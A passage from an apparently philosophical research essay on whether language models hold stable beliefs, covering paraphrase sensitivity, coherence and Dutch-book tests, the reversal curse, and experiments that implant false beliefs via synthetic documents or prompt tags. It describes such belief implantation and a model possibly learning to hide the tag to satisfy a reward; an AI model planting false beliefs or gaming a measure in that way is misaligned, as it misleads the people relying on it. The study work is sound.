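People are also inconsistent, and their answers vary with context, yet we ascribe beliefs to them with great success. In Dennett's example, anyone can predict that a person will duck if you throw a brick at him, but predicting this by tracing the light from the brick through his eyes and nerves would be hopeless. Chalmers replies similarly to the objection that language models are too unreliable to have beliefs. A model that always gives the same answer probably has a belief, even if the answer is wrong. If its answer depends on the prompt, the model may be in a state that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", or it may have beliefs only relative to a context.

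Philosophers disagree about how much this reply establishes. In their survey, Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong reasons to think that models represent the world but see the variation in models' answers as a challenge to the idea that they have stable beliefs. They also discuss Cappelen and Dever, who think no internal evidence is needed. Cappelen and Dever argue that we ordinarily and reliably say that models answer questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. But people also say that a satnav "thinks" the car is on the wrong road, so ordinary speech seems weak evidence on its own.

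A more useful question is when ascribing a belief stops helping us predict anything. Suppose a model outputs "true" for *p* in 80 of 100 varied contexts, with no pattern to the exceptions. Someone who predicts "true" every time will be right 80% of the time. If the model outputs "true" in only 50, that prediction does no better than chance. Even the 80% figure is informative only when compared with the model's rate for other claims. If the model outputs "true" for 80% of all claims, we learn nothing specific to *p* from its outputs.

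Variation that follows a pattern is less damaging. If the model says "true" in all 50 ordinary conversations and "false" in all 50 in which it plays a Victorian, ascribing a single belief to it predicts half of its answers, but ascribing a separate belief for each context predicts all of them. This works if there are far fewer kinds of context than answers. If every prompt needed its own belief, as in the extreme case of fragmentation, the ascriptions would only repeat the data. Ascription is therefore useless when it predicts no better than we could without it, or when it is as long as a list of the answers, and no fixed percentage marks that point.

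Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure a related kind of stability. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes the Oslo belief more fragile. They define the stability of a believed claim $P$ as

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x}$$

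where $x$ ranges over the other claims that the model doesn't disbelieve and $t$ is its threshold for belief. To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$, they apply a probe to the model's internal states as it reads "Given *x*, *P*". Among 12 models, the median of the average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs.

A claim's probability typically accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. When Dies and colleagues compared beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones changed more under repeated challenge in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. So even a high probability can be a poor predictor of what a model will say later in a conversation.

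Low stability isn't always a fault, though. A model should lose confidence that Oslo is in Norway if told to assume that Oslo is in Sweden, but not if told to assume that Paris is in France. The measure counts both losses equally, although only the second gives any reason to doubt that the model had a belief about Oslo.

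## Whether confidence survives a change of wording

"Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" and "*Middlemarch* is the work of which author?" mean the same thing. If a model's confidence attaches to a class of paraphrases, the model should be equally confident in the answer "George Eliot" for both questions. If confidence attaches to strings, it may differ between the two, because the model assigns separate probabilities to what follows each wording.

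An experimenter can reword the question, the answer, or the request for a confidence figure. Rewording the question or the answer expresses the same claim in different words, so it tests the two views directly. Rewording the request ("How sure are you?" instead of "How likely is it that your answer is correct?") leaves the wording of the claim unchanged, so if the figure changes, it is natural to suspect the estimator.

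### Rewording the question

Matta and colleagues took 1,500 facts from ParaRel, a collection that Elazar and colleagues published in 2021 to test whether earlier models answered reworded queries consistently. They put each fact to Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, in two wordings and drew 16 answers to each. For each wording, they measured the share of answers that matched the most common one. The two shares differed by 0.163 on average. The model's stated confidence and its yes-no probability each differed by only about 0.025 between wordings.

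The 0.025 figure is weak evidence of a stable credence, because both estimators gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1, and an estimator that always returned 1 would score perfectly on any rewording test. On a separate set of hard factual questions, both estimators were also nearly always close to 1, whether the answer was right or wrong.

The figure of 0.163 has a different weakness because it ignores which answer is most common. If 12 of 16 answers named Eliot under one wording and 12 of 16 named Brontë under the other, the shares would match even though the model's apparent confidence in Eliot had fallen sharply. The figure may therefore understate how much confidence in a particular answer changes. It may also overstate the change, because 16 answers give only a rough estimate of a probability.

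### How much of the shift is noise

Suppose that the leading answer has a true probability of 0.5 under both wordings and that the remaining answers are scattered. Each estimate from 16 answers then has a standard deviation of 0.125, and the difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation of 0.177. For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the average size of the difference is about 0.8 times that:

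$$E\,|\hat p_1 - \hat p_2| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.80 \times 0.177 \approx 0.14$$

Here $p$ is the true probability and $n$ is the number of answers per wording. So a model whose confidence didn't depend on wording could show an average shift of 0.14.

The real shift can be larger than the remaining 0.02, because independent sources of variation add as squares. Noise of 0.14 and a real shift of 0.08, for example, together produce an average difference of about 0.16. Noise also shrinks as the true probability moves away from 0.5.

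| True probability of the leading answer | Average difference from noise alone | Real average shift needed to reach 0.163 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

On these assumptions, the real shift was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on how many of the 1,500 facts the model was unsure about.

Matta and colleagues reject noise as the explanation for the shift because noise should shrink in larger samples, and the shift grew. In six models, the average gap between wordings rose from 0.44 to 0.51 when they used 16 answers per wording instead of 4. But larger samples also leave more room for a gap, which weakens this argument. Any answer that appears at all has a share of at least 0.25 when there are 4 answers, but its share can be as low as 0.06 when there are 16.

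The results for nine other models give better evidence. These models were asked about 35 facts, each in about six wordings. Noise alone could give the answer shares for a single fact a standard deviation of at most about 0.125 across wordings. The average standard deviation was higher than that in seven of the nine models, reaching 0.21 for LLaMA-3.3-70B and 0.27 for Gemma-3n-E4B. In those seven models, rewording almost certainly changed the underlying answer frequencies. Stated confidence also varied, with an average gap between the highest and lowest figures for the same fact of 0.12 to 0.64 across the nine models, so the stability in the main experiment was not typical.

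### Answers that change while the averages hold

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, removed sampling noise by having 13 models always give their most probable answer. They reworded factual questions and mathematical problems, then discarded any version that stayed too close to the original or failed either of two automatic meaning checks. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and judged that 92% to 98% of them asked the same thing.

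Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. In the worst case, 47% of questions were marked correct for some wordings and incorrect for others. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen-3 1.7B answered 16.9% of the original questions correctly. It also scored 16.9% when each question was given its most common mark across all wordings. The two marks differed on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

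Some of these changes are in whether the model answers at all. The marks for factual questions included "not attempted" as well as "correct" and "incorrect". The smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, got essentially nothing right on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, yet its marks differed on 9% of them, so it must have been switching between giving a wrong answer and giving none.

These results show that wording affects a model's probabilities, but they don't measure by how much. If a model gives Eliot a probability of 0.51 and Brontë 0.49, a rewording that transfers 0.02 from Eliot to Brontë will change its answer, while one that lowers Eliot's probability from 0.95 to 0.60 will not.

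*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. The study tested GPT-4o mini with four versions of the instructions on more than 14,000 factual questions, and with five versions on 7,870 multiple-choice questions. On the factual questions, the calibration of the model's stated confidence, meaning how closely confidence matched accuracy, was nearly the same for every version. On the multiple-choice questions, it was fairly steady in most subjects, but in history the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.35 across versions.

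Both findings can be true, partly because the researchers changed different things. Zong and colleagues reworded only the instructions, while Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions. But the findings would be compatible even if both teams had reworded the questions, because calibration is an average. Suppose a model answers twenty questions, in two groups of ten. Under one wording, it is 90% confident in each answer in the first group and gets nine right, and 50% confident in each answer in the second and gets five right. Under another wording, the two groups swap confidence levels and scores. The model's accuracy is 70% and its calibration is perfect under both wordings, although its confidence on every question has changed by 40 percentage points. Stable calibration therefore can't show that confidence attaches to a class of paraphrases.

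### Averaging over wordings

If wording disturbs a model's confidence in a question, averaging over many wordings might recover it. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, define a model's distribution of answers to a question $c$, understood as a meaning, as the average over its $m$ wordings $t_1, \dots, t_m$:

$$Q(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} Q(t_i)$$

Here $Q(t_i)$ is the distribution of answers to one wording. If the model answers "Eliot" 80% of the time to one wording of the *Middlemarch* question and 60% of the time to the other, its confidence in Eliot is 0.70.

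To test the idea, they sampled 12 answers per question, either all from one wording or spread over several. With the chat version of Llama 2, spreading the answers over six wordings raised the AUROC of their uncertainty measure from 0.79 to 0.84 on TriviaQA. With the version that had only been pretrained, it rose from 0.875 to 0.881, which is within the variation between runs.

With two wordings and six answers to each, a model unaffected by wording would still show about 17% of its variation between the wordings by chance. The pretrained model showed 34% and the chat model 38%. Wording affected both, and the chat model slightly more, so the later training that encourages truthfulness did not make the model less sensitive to phrasing.

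The improvement in AUROC fits the paraphrase view, since averaging should bring out a credence that individual wordings obscure. But averaging often improves prediction even when there is no single quantity to recover. For example, the average of six people's forecasts tends to be more accurate than a typical one of those forecasts, though it may not match any one person's credence. For simplicity, Cox and colleagues also give every wording equal weight in the formula. A different set of wordings could produce a different confidence for the same model.

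### Rewording the answer

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* tested the effect of rewording the answer by giving models an answer and having them state how likely it was to be correct. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer. The standard form received 0.114 more confidence on average than the first alternative, and 0.152 more where the two forms differed. Wording apparently affected confidence more than correctness did, since the standard right answer received only 0.056 more than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question.

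A defender of the string view can point out that the standard form was also more familiar. It matched the models' own correct answers in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative. However, an alternative form may be a different name, like "Mary Ann Evans", that the model has never connected with the standard one. A fair test would use only pairs that the model treats as equivalent. Matta and colleagues came close when they let a model sort its own answers into classes of equivalent answers, and its stated confidence still varied within the classes.

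*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. The study tested ten estimators on 11 models and gave each estimator a stability score, equal to 1 minus the average standard deviation of its confidence estimates for equivalent answers. Stated confidence scored 1.00 on a set of science questions and 0.98 on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts. These results probably differ from the TriviaQA result because the study used answers that the models had produced themselves, which should mostly be in familiar forms.

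They also measured sensitivity, which is how much more an estimator's figures differ between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones.

| Estimator | Stability, science | Sensitivity, science | Stability, PopQA | Sensitivity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Yes-no probability | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Classifier that reads only the question | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

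The classifier in the last row uses the network's internal state at the end of the question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. It is perfectly stable because its input does not include the answer. Stability is evidence of confidence in a proposition only if the estimator also distinguishes that proposition from others, and stated confidence barely did so. The yes-no probability comes closest to what the paraphrase view predicts. Xia and colleagues left out sampling confidence because their scores already require several answers to each question.

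### Rewording the request

Wording has its largest effect when the question, the answer and the claim all stay the same. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* reports the geometric mean of a fixed answer's token probabilities after different prompts, for five models and four sets of questions. This mean averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after a prompt that asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so the prompt changed the ranking of the answers as well as the general level of their scores.

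Most of the change in how well the scores ranked the answers came from asking for a short guess, not from asking about confidence. A model given only a question may well begin its reply with a full sentence, which makes the name alone an unlikely continuation even if the model would never give a different name. The string view easily accounts for this because the two figures are probabilities of the same string after two different texts. Anyone who treats them as credences has to explain why a request for brevity would make a model almost five times as confident.

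Stated confidence holds up better. When Xia and colleagues tried ten wordings of the instruction to answer, stated confidence had a robustness score of 0.99 on the science questions and 0.98 on PopQA. They calculate robustness in much the same way as stability. *Look It Up* (2025) compares two wordings of the request for confidence, on 100 questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. The confidence figures from the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, which leaves about a quarter of the variation in one set unexplained by the other. Repeating the same request would probably also leave some variation unexplained, because a model's reasoning can differ from one run to the next.

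*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) also offers a little evidence from inside a network. It identifies the components of a small Qwen model that most inflate its stated confidence. Across three rewordings of the request, six to eight of the ten most important components stayed the same. Different wordings therefore seem to engage many of the same components, although these could produce a habit of sounding confident as easily as a report of a credence.

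### Sensitivity that comes from scoring

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the way researchers score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. On a school science test, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across the templates when they scored it by the probability of each option, but only 0.005 when another language model judged the written answers by meaning.

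This is surface form competition again, since each new template changes which strings are probable. Grouping the answers by meaning removes nearly all the variation in accuracy, as expected under the paraphrase view.

Some variation in individual answers remains. When people marked the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions overall, but only 52% on a test of graduate-level science. At least one template therefore changed the result for more than a quarter of the questions, although Hua and colleagues take the overall figure as a sign that templates matter little.

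Their criticism applies less to the shift of 0.163 that Matta and colleagues found, since a language model had already sorted those answers by meaning. But if that model wrongly put answers with the same meaning into two classes under one wording and not the other, the measured confidence would change even though the answers had not.

### The same question in different languages

Translation is a harder test of the paraphrase view, because the two versions of a question may share almost no words. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) separated the languages of the question, the answer and the request to judge the answer. They used ten open models, six languages and 960 questions from each of three tests, and measured the yes-no probability.

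Changing only the language of the request, with each answer fixed, moved the average gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 0.04, a modest change given that the gap was already between 0.27 and 0.37. The language of the question could matter much more. On a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, accuracy was 0.198 higher in English than in Hindi.

The language model that Yeom and colleagues first used as a judge accepted too many wrong answers. Its marks would have hidden most of that difference, reducing the gap between English and Hindi to 0.038. They discovered this by comparing its marks with those of human reviewers, and then scored the test by whether the tested model chose the right option. Scoring that is too lenient can therefore hide real sensitivity, in addition to the false appearance of sensitivity that overly rigid scoring can create.

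Some of the remaining gap comes from faulty translations rather than from how the models handle language. Reviewers found major defects in 38 of the 144 multiple-choice items they checked, mostly options that no longer matched the originals. A model can answer a question and a bad translation of it differently without being inconsistent, because the two are different questions.

More capable models may do better. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that translating mathematical, logical and factual questions from English into Marathi changed GPT-5.4's calibration only slightly. This gives the paraphrase view some support, but confidence in individual answers could still have changed a lot, as the example of the twenty questions shows.

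### Model size and the experiment that would decide

If models come to have beliefs about the world as they grow more capable, their confidence should depend less on wording. Results for the Qwen-3 models fit this prediction. Faghih and colleagues found conflicting marks on 48% of grade-school mathematics questions for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and on 16% for the largest (32 billion). Letting the models reason at length before answering also made them more consistent. Xia and colleagues found that their own scores improved mildly with model size, though the improvement varied considerably between estimators.

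The LLaMA models that Matta and colleagues tested show the opposite pattern. The gap between the highest and lowest sampling confidence for a fact grew from 0.25 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.63 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

A likely reason is that a model has to know something about an answer before rewording can disturb it. If a small model's answers vary widely under every wording, no single answer is common enough for its share to fall much. The SimpleQA results of Faghih and colleagues fit this explanation. The smallest Qwen-3 model, which knew almost none of the answers, had conflicting marks on 8% of the questions. This rose to 47% for the next size up, then fell to 35% for the largest. Sensitivity to wording may therefore rise as a model acquires partial knowledge and fall as that knowledge becomes secure. Comparing models on facts they know equally well would separate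 this effect from any effect of size.

A better experiment would draw several hundred answers to each wording and use only wordings that the model accepts as equivalent. With 400 answers per wording, the average difference due to noise would fall from 0.14 to about 0.03 at a true probability of 0.5. Drawing two sets of answers to the same wording would measure this noise directly. The paraphrase view would gain support if, in capable models, the differences between wordings shrank to that noise level while answers with different meanings still received different confidence. The string view would gain support if the differences persisted in the most capable models and depended on how common each wording is in ordinary text. Suppose instead that sampling confidence shifted between wordings but bets and stated probabilities did not, and that those bets and probabilities were not all near certainty.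 The best explanation would then be that the model has a stable credence, which answer frequencies measure poorly.

Even if a model's confidence in a claim stayed exactly the same however the claim was worded, that would not show whether confidence attaches to paraphrase classes or to sets of possible worlds, since rewording should make no difference on either view. The two views differ over claims that are logically related but have different meanings, such as "Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*" and "Somebody wrote *Middlemarch*."

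## Whether confidence carries over to what a claim entails

A model might have a confidence of 0.8 that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* and only 0.6 that somebody wrote it. The paraphrase view allows this but the possible-worlds view doesn't, so comparing a model's confidence in a claim with its confidence in the claim's consequences should help decide between them.

### Two-step questions

Matta and colleagues tried a version of this comparison on questions that take two steps to answer. To give the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model must identify the director and then recall where that person comes from. They sampled answers to the full question and to the second step alone, with the right answer to the first step supplied. They reasoned that confidence should never be lower on the second step than on the full question, since the second step is easier, but it was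 lower in 31% of cases.

This reasoning overlooks the effect of learning the answer to the first step. Suppose a model has the following credences about a film.

| Director | American | British | Other nationalities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | 0.855 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.90 |
| Right person | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.865 | 0.05 | 0.085 | 1.00 |

The model is 90% confident in the wrong director and 95% confident that this person is American, so its credence that the director is American is about 0.86. If someone tells it who the director really is, only the second row still matters. The leading answer in that row is "British", which has 0.05 of the row's total of 0.10, so the model's confidence in it is 0.5. The model is now less sure of the director's nationality because it has learned that it was wrong about who directed the film. The test counts the drop from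 0.86 to 0.5 as a violation, although all the figures come from one coherent set of credences.

The rules of probability do set a limit, but a looser one. If $a$ is the credence in the right director and $q$ is the highest credence in any nationality given that director, then confidence in the answer to the full question must satisfy

$$\bar{c} \leq a\,q + (1 - a)$$

The last term allows for a model that is certain of its answer whenever it is wrong about the director. In the example, the limit is 0.95, so 0.86 is coherent. If the model had been 95% confident in the right director, the limit would have been about 0.53 and 0.86 would have been incoherent. Matta and colleagues measured all three quantities, so they could have counted only the cases that exceed this limit.

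Their test of conjunction has the same flaw. It multiplies confidence in the right first answer by confidence in the second step, and compares the product with confidence in the full answer. The average discrepancy was 0.257. In the example, the product is 0.05 and confidence in the full answer is 0.86, a discrepancy of more than 0.8, but the two numbers concern different propositions. The product is the credence that the director is the right person and British, while 0.86 is the credence that the director, whoever that is, is American.

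Sampling noise also inflates the count. If a model's true confidence were 0.8 on both questions, sampling 16 answers to each would show some drop in about 41% of cases. Matta and colleagues say that the drops were often substantial, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the 31% figure doesn't establish that the model's credences were ever incoherent. Rates for five other models ranged from 14% to 40%, and their standard errors imply only about 14 to 40 questions per model.

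### Negation, conjunction and related forecasts

A cleaner test is to ask a model for the probabilities of logically related claims without revealing anything new between questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, devised ten checks of this kind. One requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 1, and another requires a consequence to be at least as probable as the claim that entails it. They counted a check as failed when the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. On questions from prediction websites, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 27% of the consequence checks.

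An inequality is easier to satisfy than an equation, so the lower failure rate for consequences doesn't mean that the model handled them better. Paraphrases entail each other, so every failure on a paraphrase is also a failure of entailment in one direction. If those failures split evenly between the two directions, the model gave the first wording too much confidence relative to the second in 28% of cases, almost the same as its failure rate on consequences. A consequence is also often more probable than the claim that entails it, so those checks should have been easier to pass. On questions based on news articles, the model did somewhat better on consequences, failing 18% of the checks, compared with 26.5% for paraphrases (half of their 53% failure rate).

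Later models can do much better under some conditions. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked GPT-5 about possible state results in the 2020 US presidential election. Its probabilities that Biden and Trump would win a given state added up to 1 almost exactly, whereas people's totals differed from 1 by 0.25 on average. But GPT-5 still gave two results together a higher probability than one of them alone in 18.8% of its judgments about such combinations, compared with 58.5% for people.

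GPT-5 may have done better on negation because the prompt included its last seven answers. Each session began with the six questions about single results, so when the model was asked about Trump's chances in Ohio, its figure for Biden was still in the prompt and it only had to subtract. By the time it reached most of the combinations, those first six answers were no longer in the prompt.

The measured incoherence also depends on the estimator. Li, He and Li (2026), whose paper shares the title *Beyond Calibration* with the translation study, gave Qwen3.8-27B 160 texts to classify under one of three labels and asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. The probabilities for a label and its negation should sum to 1. The yes-no probabilities missed this total by 0.293 on average, and the stated probabilities missed it by 0.122. The yes-no totals tended to be too low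 and the stated totals slightly too high. The two estimators can't both have measured the model's credences correctly, so at least some of the incoherence came from the estimators.

Some of it may also have come from wording. Since exactly one label applies, "not A" and "either B or C" describe the same situation, but the probabilities the model gave them in yes-no questions differed by 0.106 on average. The study also checked consequences, such as whether a text that has label B lacks label A. Only 14.5% of these checks failed by more than 0.05. However, the model gave an average probability of 0.24 that a label applied and 0.50 that it didn't, so many pairs would have passed even if the two answers were unrelated.

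A poorly chosen criterion can make a check almost impossible to fail. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) defines a violation of negation as the amount by which the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to more than 1, and points out that a model can pass by endorsing neither. For the label "entailment", Qwen3.8-27B gave an average probability of 0.11 that the label applied and 0.42 that it didn't. The total is 0.47 short of 1, which this definition doesn't count as a violation. A criterion can also be too strict. When Dies and colleagues tested a truth probe's conditional probabilities against four rules of coherence, at most 0.2% of cases satisfied all four. They allowed an error of only one part in a hundred million, so the result is weak evidence of how incoherent the probabilities were.

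*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that after an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model practised forecasting, its violations fell by 75% for conjunction, 67% for consequences and 33% for paraphrases, but rose by 46% for negation. This is not what we would expect if the model had one coherent set of credences and its answers expressed them with some noise, because training that reduced the noise should then improve every check. Paleka and colleagues likewise found that adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy one check did not reliably improve the others.

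### Questions asked one at a time

Checking claims in pairs can miss an inconsistency that involves several claims at once. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, set out in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), covers every case. It states that credences are coherent if and only if there is no *Dutch book* against them, meaning a set of bets that guarantees a profit to whoever bets against them. *Revealed Rationality* recommends keeping a model in one role throughout such a test, because answers given in different roles may not agree.

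Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the theorem to 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. They showed each model a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 days and asked about 14 events, such as the next day's return falling within a certain range. Each question went to a separate conversation. Their measure of incoherence is the guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which equals

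$$\ell = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{i}\,\left|\pi(E_i) - p_i\right|$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model stated for event $E_i$, and $\pi$ ranges over all coherent sets of probabilities. The formula gives the largest change needed to turn the model's answers into the closest coherent set. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the return falling in either. The first two add up to 0.7833, about 0.033 less than the third, and changing each figure by 0.011 would close the gap.

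Average incoherence ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B was close to coherent, with an average error of only a fifth of a percentage point. But it became less coherent when the events had more logical connections, even if the number of events stayed the same. Irrelevant remarks also increased its incoherence, by up to a factor of ten. One of the most harmful was a user's comment that their gut feeling was around 70%.

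When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared. The model can evidently apply the relevant logic, but doesn't always do so when asked about one event alone. Randomness explains little of the incoherence, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. The theory of fragmented belief, which holds that different information guides different answers, predicts this kind of failure.

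The model could produce both the near-perfect agreement within one prompt and the small errors across separate conversations without having one stable set of credences. It can calculate later figures from earlier ones within a prompt, and it can make similar calculations from the same 60 returns in each conversation. The answers became more coherent when the researchers added a count of how many returns had fallen in each range.

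*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) suggests treating a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability. A fixed mixture of coherent views would not explain these failures, though, because an average of coherent credences is also coherent. If one view gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.1 to its negation, and another gives 0.3 and 0.7, an equal mixture gives 0.6 and 0.4, which still sum to 1. Incoherence would appear only if the weights changed with the question.

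### The reversal curse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a more basic failure they called the *reversal curse*. A model that learns "A is B" in training often can't supply A when asked about B. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) repeats the well-known example that a model can learn that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer and still fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. It notes that larger models have had the same problem.

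A reversal is valid only if the original fact answers the reversed question. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names doesn't ensure this. "George Eliot is a novelist" doesn't tell us which novelist someone has in mind. When the reversal is valid, the two statements are true in the same possible worlds, so on the possible-worlds view they have a single credence. Many people would also call "Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother" and "Cruise is Pfeiffer's son" paraphrases. The reversal curse is therefore as much a problem for the paraphrase view as for the possible-worlds view.

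Recent work attributes the curse mainly to the order in which models read text. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which training on facts in both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions, and concludes that models do understand inverse relations. One proposed explanation is that when a network learns to predict the mother's name from the son's, it has not yet read the mother's name, so training does little to connect her name back to his. Language models that can fill in missing words in any order seem less affected. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes one remedy for ordinary left-to-right models.

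If this explanation is right, the reversal curse is mainly a failure of recall. A model that can't name Pfeiffer's son might still agree that Tom Cruise is her son, because that question supplies both names. Its confidence measured by sampling would be low, while the probability it gives to "yes" would be high. This fits well with Hoek's question-relative account of belief, in which Juliet could recognise Romeo's number without being able to recall its last four digits. Well-known facts usually appear in both orders in ordinary text, so the problem should mostly affect obscure ones.

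### Implanted beliefs

Researchers can also study consequences by giving a model a new belief and seeing how far its effects spread. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned plausible recent events, while others were obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

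They compared three methods. In the first, prompting, they stated the claim in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 versions. In the second, direct editing, they changed selected weights to replace one stored association with another. In the third, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true, and on the same number of ordinary web pages.

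One false claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested for remote consequences by asking the model to estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, since hotter ovens should wear out sooner. They also used truth probes to examine the model's internal states, and had another model argue against each claim over several turns. The table summarises the results for all but the most obvious falsehoods, which were harder to implant.

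| Method | Model reasoned from the claim | Model kept the claim when challenged | Probe classified the claim as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Direct editing | Seldom | Seldom | Less often |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually | Usually |

The prompting results show that a model can reason from a claim without believing it. The prompted models worked out the claim's consequences but often abandoned it in a debate. People reason in a similar way when they follow the plot of a fantasy novel. The probe didn't distinguish this kind of reasoning from belief, which is a reason for caution about probes as well.

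The best evidence that a belief can carry over to its consequences comes from training on synthetic documents, but some of those consequences may have been in the training material. The researchers based each set of documents on a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, including some of its implications. Training on varied documents spread the belief further than training on paraphrases of that description, perhaps because varied documents cover more of the consequences. The scores give the share of replies that another model judged to agree with the false claim, leaving out ambiguous replies. Because these scores aren't credences, they can't show whether confidence in a consequence was at least as high as confidence in the claim.

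The model trained on the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Being asked to find errors gave the model reason to be more suspicious of the text as a whole, but a model that was confident in the law would have had little reason to pick out that statement. Separate fragments of belief for solving problems and checking texts could explain both responses, which a single credence can hardly do.

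### False claims in the prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) largely avoided the problem of teaching consequences directly. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about many false claims, putting the relevant claim in a special tag before each document. They then tested the model on claims it had seen no documents about. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. If the model accepts this, it should give a very high figure when asked for the elevation of Canada's capital.

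The main measure, the *belief rate*, is the share of replies that rely on the claim without attributing it to the prompt. On simple questions about the new claims, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On questions about consequences, the trained model usually came close to models trained on documents about the specific claim. It did worse on claims about events after its training data ended, and it was more likely to give up a claim when repeatedly contradicted.

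The belief rate counts replies that accept a claim without mentioning its source. In a smaller experiment, the original model went along with the claim in 30% of its replies, and in 8% of all replies it did so without mentioning the prompt. After training on 40 claims, these figures were 57% and 32%. The trained model accepted the claim more often and, when it did, mentioned the prompt less often. Only the first change is clearly a sign of belief, since people often believe something and remember where they read it.

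Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the network by translating the activity of its middle layers into words and measuring how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false claim, but in the trained model they appeared about as strongly for false claims in the tag as for true ones. This makes it less likely that the trained model was only pretending to believe the claims, although a model could disbelieve a claim without representing the word "false".

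Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model further, rewarding it for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate again, but they warn that it also made the measure less trustworthy. The reward was almost identical to the measure, so the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without becoming more confident in the claim.

Training against consistency checks would create the same difficulty. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that developers could use their measure of incoherence as a training reward, and Matta and colleagues suggest something similar for their own tests. A model trained this way might acquire one set of credences that guides all its answers, or it might only learn to produce numbers that add up. To tell which had happened, researchers would need tests not used in training, such as bets or estimates that depend on the claim without mentioning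 it.

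## What it means to call a model calibrated

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, 90% of those it gives with 90% confidence are right, and so on. Coherence, by contrast, concerns whether the model's confidence figures are consistent with each other. To check calibration, an evaluator needs a confidence figure and a mark for each answer, both of which depend on what counts as the same answer.

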